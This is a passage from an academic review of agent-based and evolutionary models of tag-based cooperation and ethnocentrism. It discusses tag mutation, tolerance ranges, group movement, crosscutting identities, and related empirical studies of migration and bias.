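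Ichinose and colleagues also tested movement that ignored tags, with the bonus at 10 percent, and found much less cooperation than when tags guided movement. When agents moved with a probability of up to 30 percent, those that helped only agents with the other tag won, because they met such agents more often than agents with their own tag.

Universal cooperators had little chance in any of these runs because half of the agents started out helping only their own tag, the other half helped only the other tag, and mutations to these rules were tiny. The model is good evidence that movement can sort agents by group, but weak evidence about whether universal cooperators could win if present from the start.

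### Evidence from human migration

De and colleagues compared their model with data from the 50 US states, measuring a state's mobility by the share of its residents born elsewhere. Residents of more mobile states expressed more interest in other cultures (correlation 0.61). They were less inclined to agree that Americans should always buy American products (−0.65) or that the government should restrict imports (−0.58). They also scored somewhat higher on the personality trait openness to experience (0.32).

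These correlations are strong, but they do not show that moving makes people less ethnocentric. Open people are more likely to move, so the influence may run the other way. States also differ in wealth, age and industry, which could affect both migration and opinions about trade. The measure counts everyone born outside the state, including people born abroad, who may be interested in other cultures for reasons unrelated to mobility. The questions also do not directly test the model's prediction that people in mobile places judge others by their individual conduct. One of the researchers, the psychologist Michele Gelfand, cautioned in the University of Maryland's *Moving Matters* (2015) that such an abstract model will not apply to every real situation.

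Jin, Calanchini and Ratliff (2025), in *County-to-county migration is associated with county-level racial bias*, followed the same counties over time. They combined census records of about 52 million people who moved between counties from 2006 to 2020 with measures of preference for White over Black Americans. The measures came from visitors to Project Implicit, a website that offers tests of bias. For each county, they averaged the bias of newcomers' previous counties, weighted by how many people came from each.

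Counties whose newcomers came from more biased places were more biased afterwards, even allowing for their earlier bias. The correlation was 0.38 for implicit bias, inferred from reaction times, and 0.40 for self-reported bias. The volume of migration mattered much less. Counties with more newcomers had very slightly lower implicit bias in two of the three periods, and no lower self-reported bias in any of them. Jin and colleagues had expected newcomers' origins to matter more where newcomers made up a larger share of the population, but found no consistent effect.

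This is some evidence against the idea that movement reduces bias regardless of who moves. But Jin and colleagues assumed that movers had the average bias of the county they left, rather than measuring the movers' own attitudes. People who leave may differ from those who stay, and may choose places that already suit their views. A county's later average also includes the newcomers, so it can change even if no established resident's bias does.

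## Tags that mutate, get copied or can be switched

On the standard grid, an agent's colour tag almost never changes, so it is a good guide to family and therefore a fair guide to strategy. A tag that changes more often is a worse guide to both. A less reliable tag benefits universal cooperators only if something other than the tag still brings helpers together.

Random mutation changes an offspring's tag but not its strategy, so members of one family can belong to different groups and still behave alike. Imitation keeps tag and strategy linked when a learner copies both from a successful agent, but a learner that copies only the tag can join a cooperative group without helping anyone. Agents may also switch groups deliberately, as they do with cultural groups in Hales's model. The link between tag and strategy then survives if helpers move together, but breaks if selfish agents move with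 them.

People sometimes create a link between tags and behaviour themselves. In an experiment by Efferson, Lalive and Fehr, subjects chose one of two arbitrary markers and an action in a coordination game each round. They tended to change both the marker and the action or neither, so the markers came to indicate behaviour, and subjects began to prefer partners with their own marker. In a coordination game both players gain by matching actions, so neither benefits from a misleading marker. In the donation game, however, a selfish agent gains by displaying the tag of agents that help each other.

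### Random tag mutation on the grid

Ethnocentric agents on the standard grid lose their lead as colour's mutation rate rises above half a percent of births, the rate at which the two rules of behaviour still mutate.

| Offspring that change colour | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (standard) | Ethnocentric agents dominate |
| 30% | Universal cooperators overtake ethnocentric agents |
| 60% | Agents that help only outsiders overtake ethnocentric agents too |
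| 75% | Colour no longer indicates descent |
| 90% | Agents that help only outsiders outnumber universal cooperators |

Tag mutation can favour universal cooperation because it gives relatives different tags. At a mutation rate of 30 percent, a child's tag differs from its parent's 30 percent of the time, and two siblings' tags differ 48 percent of the time. Ethnocentric relatives then often refuse to help one another, while universal cooperators still help their whole family.

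In standard runs, parents and children make up 43 percent of an agent's neighbours, and more distant relatives about 32 percent. If families stay where they are, a mutation rate of 30 percent gives roughly two fifths of these relatives another colour. By this rough calculation, relatives then make up about 60 percent of an agent's neighbours in other groups, compared with 17 percent in standard runs, and still almost 90 percent of neighbours in its own group. Both shares exceed the one third needed to justify helping at the standard cost, so helping everyone is worthwhile.

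The same calculation puts the turning point closer to 10 percent than to 30, so it overestimates how well universal cooperators do. Much of the gap probably arises because relatives do not always share a strategy.

At a tag mutation rate of 60 percent, most children have a different colour from their parent, so agents that help only outsiders help more of their family than ethnocentric agents do. They also help more strangers, because three of the four colours count as outsiders, which may be why they overtake ethnocentric agents at 60 percent but not at 50. The 90 percent case is a curiosity, since parents almost never pass on their tag at that rate.

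Ethnocentric agents also lose if they often fail to recognise their own group. In another set of runs, colours were as stable as usual, but ethnocentric agents sometimes mistook an insider for an outsider and refused to help. They never mistook an outsider for an insider. Universal cooperators took over once ethnocentric agents refused half of the insiders they met.

The border example from the standard model gives a similar figure. If ethnocentric agents misread insiders with probability e, the border agent's chance of reproducing falls from 21 percent to 21 − 6e percent, which is below the universal cooperator's 17 percent when e exceeds two thirds. Outsiders in these runs are still mostly unrelated, and helping them brings no net benefit. Universal cooperators win only because ethnocentric agents lose even more by refusing to help their own relatives.

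Such errors may not last if agents can evolve better perception. In *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) let the ability to read tags vary and be inherited. Their agents have a separate rule for each tag and do not compare other agents' tags with their own. Populations that began unable to perceive tags evolved at least partial perception.

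### Free movement between groups

*Evolution of in-group favoritism* (Fu, Tarnita and colleagues, 2012) uses a model without a grid, in which agents belong to M groups and every agent plays with every other. An agent helps members of its own group with probability p and outsiders with probability q. Full favouritism is (p, q) = (1, 0), universal cooperation is (1, 1) and selfishness is (0, 0), but p and q can take any values between 0 and 1.

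Agents with higher payoffs attract more imitators, who copy their strategy and join their group. Successful groups therefore grow, while others can empty and later fill up again. Occasionally an imitator adopts a random strategy or joins a random group. Groups never fight or replace one another.

Without selection, p and q would both average one half. Under weak selection, Fu and colleagues found that the favoured strategies are those below the line

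q = K(p − 1/2) + 1/2,

where K depends on b/c, the number of groups and the two error rates. If K is positive, selection favours full favouritism most; if K is negative, it favours selfishness most. K never exceeds 1, so the line never passes above the corner (1, 1), and selection never favours universal cooperation.

Average help for outsiders stays below one half whatever the settings, because everyone meets and competes with everyone else. If insiders are more alike than average, outsiders must be less alike than average, so helping outsiders mostly benefits rival strategies. In the formulas for many groups and rare strategy errors, selection opposes such help even when the helper gives up nothing.

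Fu and colleagues point out that substantial help for outsiders can persist alongside favouritism, as it does among people. In their model, though, helping outsiders brings the helper no net benefit. It persists because agents change strategy at random and selection is too weak to remove it.

Help within groups can pay, and it does so most easily when agents move at a moderate rate. Let ν be the probability that an imitator lands in a random group, multiplied by the population size. In a large population with rare strategy errors, selection favours full favouritism most when

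b/c > (ν + 2)/(M − 1) + M(ν² + 3ν + 3)/((M − 1)ν(ν + 2)).

With ten groups, this gives the following thresholds:

| Movement rate ν | Required b/c |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |

The best rate of movement is roughly the square root of M. If agents move much less, they all end up in the same group, where selfish agents exploit the helpers. If they move much more, each group contains a random mixture of strategies, so membership doesn't predict who will help. Selfishness becomes the most favoured strategy at both extremes.

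More groups make favouritism easier to sustain. At the best movement rate, the required b/c falls from about 7.2 with two groups to 2.1 with ten and 1.2 with a hundred. Fu and colleagues therefore predict that people who grew up among many possible groups will show a stronger bias, but they do not test this quantitatively.

Very unstable groups thus lead to selfishness in this model, whereas very unstable colours lead to universal cooperation on the grid, because agents there still live among their relatives after the colours have become useless. Neighbours, whatever their colours, are more alike than two agents picked from the whole population, so a universal cooperator's help still goes mostly to other helpers. In the model without a grid, only group membership brings helpers together. Once random movement has broken the link between membership and strategy, helpers and selfish agents receive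 the same amount of help, but only the helpers give something up to provide it.

### Selfish agents under a cooperative tag

Selfish agents do well when they carry a tag that attracts help. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) examines the consequences in a population with K tags where any two agents can meet. Cooperators help all agents with their own tag and nobody else. The other agents are selfish.

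Suppose every agent is a red cooperator. A red selfish agent appears, takes help without giving any, and is copied until cooperation disappears. Eventually a mutation produces a blue cooperator. While it is alone, it neither gives nor receives help, so it does exactly as well as the red selfish agents and may vanish by chance. If a few more blue cooperators happen to appear first, they help one another, do better than the rest and take over. Blue selfish agents then appear, and the cycle repeats. In one run with 50 agents, red selfish agents invaded after about 1,200 learning events, blue cooperation became established after about 4,500, and blue selfish agents invaded after about 6,000.

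Cooperation is the more common state over time if new tags appear often enough. Let u be the rate of mutations that change only the strategy, and v the rate of mutations that change strategy and tag together. In a contest under one tag, selfish agents have an advantage proportional to 2c. In a contest between cooperators with one tag and selfish agents with another, cooperators have an advantage proportional to b − c, because only they receive any help. Weighting each contest by how often mutation starts it gives v(b − c) > 2uc, or

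b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

This result assumes weak selection, rare mutations and a large population. If every combination of tag and strategy is equally likely to arise, v is K − 1 times u, and the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). The ratio must exceed 3 with two tags and 1.5 with five, and this threshold approaches 1 as the number of tags grows.

If separate genes control tag and strategy, one mutation rarely changes both, and the required ratio becomes very large. Traulsen and Nowak consider equal rates more plausible in a cultural setting, where someone who sees that cooperation among reds has collapsed may decide to switch to blue and start cooperating again. They compare this with file-sharing networks, where contributors set up a new network once too many members only download.

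This result supports cooperation, but not universal cooperation. The model contains no universal cooperators, and a new tag protects helpers only because it lets them refuse to help everyone with the old one. Cooperation also collapses completely for long periods, even when it is the more common state on average.

Jansen and van Baalen had introduced the idea in 2006, with agents on a grid and separate genes for tag and strategy. According to *Evolution of joint cooperation under phenotypic variations*, they found that a tight link between the two genes reduced the variety of tags and led to little altruism. A somewhat looser link let many tags coexist and raised altruism to high levels, but too loose a link did not work. On a grid, cooperation under different tags can persist side by side, so it does not have to collapse everywhere before starting again.

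Helpers whose tag is common find more partners who will help them, so their tag can spread until everyone has it and it no longer distinguishes anyone. Biologists call this problem Crozier's paradox. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox* notes that tag mutation can keep tags diverse even when selection works against diversity.

### How quickly tags can usefully change

Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, found that frequent tag mutation can help cooperators even without spatial structure. Their tags are whole numbers with no upper or lower limit, and a mutation makes an offspring's tag one higher or lower than its parent's. Cooperators help only agents with the same tag.

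Two families that separated long ago have usually drifted to different numbers, so agents with the same number tend to be close relatives. With 100 agents and a 25 percent chance of a step in each direction, two randomly chosen agents have the same number about 7 percent of the time. In the best case for cooperators, when tags mutate often, strategies mutate rarely and the population is large, selection favours cooperators if b/c exceeds 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15.

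The result seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, who found that too much movement destroys cooperation, but the findings differ because of how many tags are available. In Kroumi's model of imperfect recognition, tags are also unlimited but can consist of several traits. With two or more traits, the required b/c falls towards 1 as tag mutation becomes more frequent. *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (Kroumi, 2026) presents a later model with a finite number of tags. The required ratio then grows without limit as tag mutation becomes very rare or very frequent, so an intermediate rate works best.

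Agents can share a tag long after their strategies have diverged if tags rarely change. When tags change rapidly and there are only a limited number of them, unrelated agents repeatedly end up with the same tag by chance. An unlimited number of tags avoids this second problem because families whose tags have diverged rarely share a tag again.

Strategy mutation also weakens the link between tag and strategy, but no intermediate rate helps cooperation in these models. Antal and colleagues, Fu and colleagues and Kroumi all found that higher rates make cooperation harder. Strategy mutation produces selfish agents with cooperative tags, whereas tag mutation can give families new tags that separate them from selfish agents.

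### When unstable tags help everyone

Tags that change can therefore support cooperation in a mixed population, but only among agents that keep discriminating by tag. Universal cooperators win only if helpers stay together for some reason unrelated to the tag and don't lose too much by helping.

*Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels* (Flaig and Houy, 2020) provides a separate test of inherited and random tags. The model filled a 50-by-50 grid with agents, each with one of two tags and eight neighbours. Every generation, all agents were replaced at once. Each site went to the offspring of a nearby agent, and agents that earned more had better odds of being the parent. When benefits were high, ethnocentric agents won if offspring inherited their parent's tag, but universal cooperators won if offspring received a random tag. Selfish agents won in both cases when benefits were low.

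Between these ranges, at a benefit of about 4.2 times the cost, about 50 percent of agents with random tags were selfish and 40 percent helped only outsiders. Helpers of outsiders did well because reproduction depends on earning more than one's neighbours. In random starting populations containing only ethnocentric agents and helpers of outsiders, both types earned the same on average, but helpers of outsiders left 1.12 offspring each and ethnocentric agents 0.88, because the two types' earnings were related differently to their neighbours' earnings. This result held only for a narrow range of settings and disappeared with four neighbours instead of eight.

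The cost of helping should matter on the standard grid too. A randomly assigned colour is as uninformative as a hidden one, and hiding colours seriously reduced cooperation only when the cost of helping was high. Frequent colour mutation would probably have the same effect, with universal cooperators replacing ethnocentric agents when the cost is low and selfish agents replacing them when it is high.

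Deliberate switching is less likely than random mutation to support cooperation. Random mutation spreads helpers and selfish agents evenly over the tags, but selfish agents that can choose a tag will take the one that gets them the most help. Favouring one's own group then stops being an advantage, and helping everyone does no better, since universal cooperators help the same selfish newcomers. Agents then need some other way to recognise helpers, such as the memory of individual partners that allowed tit-for-tat to spread among De and colleagues' mobile agents.

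## How similar a partner must be: ranges of tolerance

In most of the models so far, two tags either match or differ. Many real markers, such as accents, vary by degree, so an agent that relies on one needs a limit on how different a partner can be and still receive help. This limit is the agent's tolerance. An agent with very wide tolerance behaves like a universal cooperator, and one with very narrow tolerance behaves like an ethnocentric agent. Wide tolerance rarely lasts in the models, even though widening it seems to offer a gradual route from favouritism to universal cooperation.

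### The tolerance rule

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, gave each agent a tag t between 0 and 1 and a tolerance T of zero or more. Agent A helps agent B if

|t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A.

Only the helper's tolerance counts, so A can help B even if B would refuse to help A. Each agent's in-group is the set of agents whose tags fall within its tolerance, so there are no fixed groups.

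Suppose three agents each have one chance to help each of the other two, with b = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Agent | Tag | Tolerance | Helps | Gets help from | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | B | C | 0.9 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.01 | nobody | A and C | 2.0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.12 | A and B | nobody | −0.2 |

The less tolerant an agent is, the more it earns. If A copies B's tag and tolerance, the two help each other because their tags are identical, and each earns 1.9. If C copies them too, all three help one another and earn 1.8 each, although tolerance has fallen to 0.01 for all of them.

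### One generation, and the waves that follow

Riolo and colleagues simulated 100 agents. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help a randomly chosen partner. It then compares its score with another random agent's and copies that agent's tag and tolerance if the other agent scored higher. Each agent then has a 10 percent chance of receiving a new random tag. It also has a 10 percent chance of a small change in tolerance, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model sets negative tolerances to zero. Agents have no memory and seldom meet the same partner twice, so they cannot return favours.

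Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6 percent of encounters. Their average tolerance was only 0.019, so the range of tags they would help covered less than 4 percent of the scale. They helped most partners because most partners had almost the same tag as they did.

Agents started with random tolerances averaging about 0.5, and they helped about 67 percent of the time. In one typical run, average tolerance had fallen to 0.020 by generation 70 and the rate of help had fallen to 43 percent, because less tolerant agents received help from more tolerant ones and gave less. Then a few agents with similar tags prospered by helping each other, and their descendants formed a cluster that made up 75 to 80 percent of the population. Starting every agent at a tolerance of 0.5 made no lasting difference.

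A dominant cluster doesn't last either. While nearly everyone has the same tag, a more tolerant agent loses almost nothing, so tolerance drifts upwards. Riolo and colleagues measured an average tolerance of 0.010 when a cluster became dominant and 0.027 at its end. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag lies within the cluster's range but whose own tolerance is too narrow to include the cluster. It receives help from most partners and rarely gives any, so it leaves many copies. These copies share a tag and help each other but not the old cluster, and the overall rate of help drops sharply. The rate recovers once the new cluster has replaced the old one, and tolerance starts to drift upwards again.

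Help was common only when c was low and agents had enough chances to help. The helping rate stayed near 74 percent for c up to 0.3, fell to 60 percent at c = 0.4 and was almost zero at 0.6. With one or two chances per generation instead of three, it stayed below 5 percent.

### Whether agents could refuse

In this model, two agents with identical tags are at distance zero, and tolerance cannot fall below zero, so they always help each other. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that this rule built in the cooperation the model was supposed to explain. Ten generations after a cluster became dominant, 97 percent of its members had exactly the same tag and so could not refuse to help one another.

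Roberts and Sherratt repeated the simulations with one change, letting tolerance fall to minus one millionth, at which an agent refuses to help anyone, even agents with its own tag. The rate of help fell from 73.6 to 1.48 percent. Agents with the same tag now faced the ordinary donation game, in which a refuser among helpers always does best.

Riolo and colleagues replied that the changed model produced refusers unusually often. The size of the mutations supports this, since about one in six tolerance mutations is large enough to turn a helper with a tolerance of 0.01 into a refuser, and at a tolerance of zero half are. They had repeated the experiment with less biased mutations, and also with a separate trait that switched helping off. They report that cooperation could emerge in both versions, depending on how often refusers arose, how many partners agents met and how much helping cost.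 They agreed that refusers can invade any single cluster, but argued that another cluster with more reliable helpers can then grow and replace it.

The same process sustains cooperation in Traulsen and Nowak's model, where helpers escape selfish agents by adopting new tags. Traulsen and Nowak also found that frequent mutations raise the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires, which fits the reply's emphasis on how often refusers arise. The reply is plausible in principle, but it gives no rates of help to compare with the 1.48 percent. It also argues that cooperation can persist as tags change, but doesn't show that wide tolerance can survive.

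Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model independently in *Replication, Replication and Replication* and tested whether tolerance mattered. The table gives the rate of help in the main variants, with three chances to help per generation and c = 0.1.

| Version of the model | Encounters with help |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% |
| Tolerance set to zero for every agent | 75.3% |
| Agents may refuse identical tags | 1.48% |
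| Help only if the distance is strictly smaller than T | 0.0% |
| Slight random error whenever an agent copies a tag | 4.0% |

Setting every agent's tolerance to zero, so that agents helped only exact matches, made help slightly more common. Agents with different tags almost never helped each other, even when the rules allowed it. A slight error in copying tags nearly eliminated help, although the copies were still very similar to the originals. Edmonds and Hales concluded that the model shows cooperation among exact copies that have to help each other, not among agents that are merely similar.

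The 75.3 percent comes from a version that settles tied scores by chance. To match the original results closely, Edmonds and Hales had to assume that an agent with a tied score keeps its own traits. Under that rule, agents with zero tolerance gave no help, probably because all agents start with different tags, so nobody helps, everybody scores zero and nobody copies anyone. Some tolerance is then needed to start the first cluster, but not to maintain it.

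### What raises and lowers tolerance

*A minimal model for tag-based cooperation* (Traulsen and Schuster, 2003) reduced the model to two tags, red and blue, and two levels of tolerance. Tolerant agents help everyone and intolerant agents help only those with their own tag, so the model compares universal cooperators with ethnocentric agents and includes no selfish agents. As in the earlier models, the ethnocentric agents' advantage comes only from encounters with agents of the other tag.

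In a population that is entirely red, the two strategies earn the same, b − c per encounter, because nobody ever meets a blue agent. Suppose a share y of the red agents are universal cooperators and one blue ethnocentric agent appears. Universal cooperators help it and it gives nothing back, so it earns yb on average. It does better than the red agents if yb > b − c, or

y > 1 − c/b.

If helping costs a tenth of the benefit, the red population is vulnerable to a newcomer only when more than 90 percent of its members are universal cooperators. If helping costs four tenths of the benefit, that threshold falls to 60 percent. The ethnocentric agents protect the others by giving the newcomer nothing.

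Selection alone never pushes y over this threshold, so the model has no waves unless something else makes agents more tolerant. Traulsen and Schuster added a small, steady conversion of ethnocentric agents into universal cooperators with the same tag, and red-tagged and blue-tagged agents then took turns dominating the population. They found that the original model also drifts toward tolerance, because it resets negative tolerance values to zero. When they repeated its simulations, 50.0 percent of tolerance mutations raised tolerance and only 39.8 percent lowered it. The mutation rule thus produced the periods of higher tolerance, and selection ended each of them.

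In a finite population, chance can take the place of this built-in drift. Traulsen (2008), in *Mechanisms for similarity based cooperation*, analysed universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents in a population with any number of tags and no spatial structure. While everyone has the same tag, universal cooperators can spread by luck, and ethnocentric agents with another tag later replace them. Under weak selection, universal cooperators average less than half the population however many tags there are, and simulations with five tags gave the same result under stronger selection. Universal cooperators did better when tag and strategy changed together less often, but they still averaged less than half.

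Wide tolerance does no better when agents help gradually less as the distance between tags grows. Kroumi found that sharper discrimination makes cooperation easier to sustain even when the number of tags is finite.

### Broad categories and a broader in-group

Agents can also become more inclusive by using coarser categories. If tags are evenly spread and agents sort them into K equal categories, each agent counts about 1/K of the population as its in-group. Two categories are about as inclusive as a tolerance of 0.25, which accepts half of the scale. This resembles a familiar proposal for reducing human prejudice by persuading members of rival groups to see themselves as one larger group.

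When agents have individual tolerance ranges, one with a narrower range can take help from another without returning it. Shared categories prevent this, because if A places B in its own category, B does the same with A. This holds only if every agent uses the same categories. If agents can still see finer differences, those that help only their own narrow group can take help from those that help the whole category without returning it, just as blue ethnocentric agents do with red universal cooperators. On the standard grid, where agents cannot subdivide a colour, favouritism still dominated when there were only two colours.

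A selfish agent is a greater danger because it needs only the right tag to receive help. Suppose 100 agents form ten groups of ten, and each agent has one chance to help every other agent but helps only its own group, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each agent earns 18 points. If one turns selfish, it earns 27 and the other nine members of its group earn 15 each, so others have reason to copy it. But once fewer than six helpers remain in that group, its selfish members earn less than the 18 points earned by helpers in the other groups. Agents then have more reason to copy those helpers, as long as the other groups remain intact.

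If all 100 agents form a single group instead, the first selfish agent earns 297 points and everyone else earns 195. Refusal can then spread until nobody helps, and there is no separate group of helpers to copy. Smaller groups limit how far free riding spreads, but they do not prevent it.

Merging categories also makes it harder to meet Traulsen and Nowak's condition for helpers to be more common than selfish agents. With only one category, no benefit is large enough to meet it, because helpers have no other tag to start again under.

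Traulsen also let universal cooperators, ethnocentric agents and selfish agents compete in a large population under weak selection. Universal cooperators averaged less than a third of the population. When b was five times c, selfish agents averaged less than a third if there were more than three categories and more than a third if there were fewer. Merging categories thus increases the number of agents each helper is willing to help, but it can also increase the number of selfish agents.

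Putting everyone in a single category has the same effect as hiding the tags. On the standard grid, hiding the tags seriously reduced cooperation only when helpers had to give up a lot. An all-inclusive group can therefore survive if helpers give up little and already live next to each other.

### Tolerance that responds to exploitation

Traulsen and Claussen (2004), in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, looked for a way to make wide tolerance last. They placed red and blue agents on a grid, where each agent interacted with its eight neighbours and copied the most successful of them. Agents could again be universal cooperators or ethnocentric, but not selfish. Most became ethnocentric, and the colours separated. Universal cooperators survived mainly where enough neighbours supported them, and those that helped across a border lost out to ethnocentric agents on the other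 side.

Traulsen and Claussen then let agents adjust their tolerance to what they expected their neighbours to do next. An agent became tolerant if all its neighbours were about to have its own colour, and intolerant if at least two neighbours were about to take its help without returning it. When a helper gave up less than 40 percent of what the recipient gained, the grid settled into a state in which agents helped neighbours of either colour, though the colours remained as segregated as before. Letting agents become intolerant thus increased the number of tolerant ones, because exploiters could no longer advance into tolerant areas. Traulsen and Claussen compare this with tit-for-tat.

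The result is fragile. It appeared only when all agents updated simultaneously, and intolerant agents persisted everywhere once the cost of helping exceeded half the benefit. The rule is also cruder than tit-for-tat, because an agent that becomes intolerant refuses every neighbour of the other colour, including those that would have helped it. Most importantly, Traulsen and Claussen point out that the rule cannot protect helpers from selfish agents, which always earn more than the cooperators next to them. An intolerant agent still helps everyone of its own colour, so it has no defence against selfish agents of that colour.

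Wide tolerance therefore does not last by itself in these models. When agents can discriminate, less tolerant agents displace more tolerant ones, even if nobody is entirely selfish. When agents cannot discriminate, helpers need to be neighbours already or have some way to identify and exclude selfish agents that share their tag. A tolerance range of any width cannot identify those agents, because it measures only how similar a partner looks.

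## Crosscutting identities and tags with several dimensions

Agents on the standard grid have a single tag, but people belong to many groups, such as a religion, a trade and a political party. Two identities are aligned if people who share one usually share the other, and crosscutting if people who share one are not much more or less likely to share the other.

The idea that crosscutting identities reduce conflict is old. Mäs, Flache and colleagues (2012), in *In the Short Term We Divide, in the Long Term We Unite*, quote a 1920 textbook by the sociologist Edward Ross. Ross argued that tension between Christians and Jews eases when a labour dispute sets employers against workers within both religions. But if all the employers are white and all the workers are black, the racial and labour conflicts deepen each other.

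A crosscutting trait might lead agents that help only their own kind to help some agents across every group division. Whether it does depends on how many traits two agents must share before one helps the other.

### The matching rule

Suppose agents are red or blue and round or square, with each colour and shape equally common. If the traits are independent, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. If they are perfectly aligned, all red agents might be round and all blue ones square. The table shows what share of the population an agent is willing to help.

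| An agent helps partners that match on | Independent traits | Aligned traits |
|---|---|---|
| At least one trait | 75% | 50% |
| Colour, whatever the shape | 50% | 50% |
| Both traits | 25% | 50% |

Crosscutting therefore widens cooperation if one match is enough and narrows it if both traits must match. Extra traits strengthen both effects. With three independent traits, an agent that requires one match helps 87.5 percent of the population, and an agent that requires three helps 12.5 percent.

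The traits need not be completely independent. If r is the correlation between them, the share that matches on at least one trait is (3 − r²)/4, and the share that matches on both is (1 + r²)/4. At a correlation of 0.5, these shares are 69 and 31 percent, close to the 75 and 25 percent for independent traits.

The looser rule is hard to sustain, for the same reason that wide tolerance is. Suppose partners meet at random, the traits are independent, b = 3 and c = 1. If everyone requires only one match, each agent earns 1.5 points per encounter. An agent that requires two matches receives help from three quarters of its partners but helps only a quarter, so it earns 2 points. If competition spreads this stricter rule to everyone, each agent earns only 0.5 points, which is less than the 1 point it would earn if the traits were aligned.

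People do not seem to treat one shared trait as enough either. *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy* (Houf and Schwieren, 2026) reports an experiment with 376 participants from two German universities. A participant's in-group shared four markers: a preference for one of two painters, a university, an experimental session and a group task. For 60 rounds, participants rolled a die in private and allocated tokens by a rule that nobody could enforce, so they could break it to favour a group.

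Participants treated a group that shared only one marker with them like a group that shared none. When a group shared two markers with them, including the university, they gave it exactly what the rule prescribed, but only in the second half of the experiment, after seeing the instructions and the groups again. This fits a threshold better than goodwill that grows with every shared marker. But giving tokens to one group left fewer for another, so the experiment may understate how readily people help a partly similar group when no rival group loses by it.

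### Membership in several groups at once

Tarnita, Antal and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations*, calculated how large the benefit of help must be for cooperation to succeed when cooperators require more or fewer shared groups before helping. Each agent belongs to K of M groups, and two agents play one donation game for every group they share. Cooperators help partners who share at least L groups with them, and all other agents are selfish. Learners copy a successful agent's strategy and memberships, but occasionally choose a random strategy or random groups.

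The table gives results for 100 agents and ten groups, with agents changing groups at the rate that suits cooperators best. The third column shows the share of partners who would qualify for help if memberships were random. The share is higher in the model because agents copy each other's memberships.

| Groups per agent (K) | Shared groups required (L) | Partners that qualify | Required b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
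| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 3.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 71% | 4.29 |
| 3 | 2 | 18% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 1% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1 | 99.6% | 7.94 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.16 |

Belonging to more groups makes cooperation easier to sustain only if cooperators are selective about whom they help. If they help only agents who share all their groups, the memberships work like one composite tag. There are 45 ways to belong to two of ten groups and 252 ways to belong to five, so cooperators can often start again under a combination that selfish agents have not reached. If one shared group is enough, selfish agents can get help from almost anyone, and the benefit of cooperation must be much larger for cooperation to survive.

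These figures come from separate contests, each between one kind of cooperator and selfish agents. Tarnita and colleagues did not let stricter and looser cooperators compete with each other, so their results show what inclusive cooperation requires but not whether it would survive against favouritism.

### Fixed ethnicity and changeable culture

Agents might also choose which traits define their in-group. In *Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism*, Hales and Edmonds (2018) modelled 1,000 agents, each with one of two equally common ethnicities that never change. Each agent also has one of 1,000 possible cultural tags and a rule that defines its in-group as agents of the same ethnicity, agents with the same cultural tag, agents that match on both, or everyone. Two further traits determine whether the agent helps its in-group and whether it helps outsiders.

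In every cycle, each agent has one chance to help a random member of its in-group, or a random member of the population if its in-group is empty. The benefit of help is twice its cost. The agent then compares its payoff with that of a random agent from the whole population and, if the other agent did better, copies all of that agent's traits except ethnicity. Cultural tags mutate at 1 percent per cycle, ten times the rate of the other traits.

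Over the last 1,000 cycles of 20 runs, agents helped in 92 percent of encounters. About 80 percent of agents defined their in-group by culture alone, 20 percent by culture and ethnicity together, and hardly any by ethnicity alone. About 40 percent of acts of help crossed ethnic lines, compared with the 50 percent expected if agents ignored ethnicity. But less than 1 percent crossed cultural lines, so favouritism had mostly moved from ethnicity to culture.

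Cultural groups rise and fall like the tags in Traulsen and Nowak's model, and helpers move to other groups once selfish agents have invaded their own. Agents cannot change their ethnicity this way, which is probably why groups based on ethnicity alone never succeeded.

Ethnic discrimination still returned in bouts. In some runs, agents that required both traits to match made up most of the population for long periods. Help between ethnicities then almost stopped, although the total amount of help stayed high. In other runs, these agents stayed uncommon, or spread and then declined.

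The bouts depend on chance in the first few cycles of a group's life. If a new group has two members of different ethnicities and both require a full match, they refuse to help each other and the group usually dies out. If they share an ethnicity, the group does as well as one that ignores ethnicity. Recruits of the other ethnicity later copy the full-match rule along with everything else. Once the group has at least two members of each ethnicity, everyone can find a partner to help, and the rule is no longer a handicap.

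Hales and Edmonds checked this explanation against groups that grew to at least ten members. Of those with the stricter rule, almost 70 percent had a single ethnicity when they had two members, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Large groups also produce most of the mutants that start new groups, so a rule that becomes common tends to stay common for a while.

Only about 4 percent of agents used the stricter rule with four ethnicities, and about 2 percent with eight, because small groups were less often uniform by chance. In populations of fewer than 500 agents, the share rose to an average of about 40 percent and exceeded 90 percent in some runs.

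This model provides little evidence on whether universal cooperators can beat ethnocentric agents. Agents look for partners within their own in-group, so whether they would help outsiders rarely affects their payoffs. The model also omits the most inclusive rule for using two traits, which is to help anyone who matches on either.

### Mixed descent

Mouri and Shultz tested something close to this inclusive rule in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*. They added mating to the standard grid. Two neighbours can have offspring only if at least one is willing to help the other. The offspring inherits each of its two rules of behaviour from a randomly chosen parent.

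Mouri and Shultz compared three ways of classifying the offspring of parents from different groups. In the first, the offspring takes one parent's tag. In the second, its tag is a blend, and only agents with the same mixture of ancestry count as its group. In the third, agents count as the same group if they share any ancestry that makes up at least a quarter of an agent's descent.

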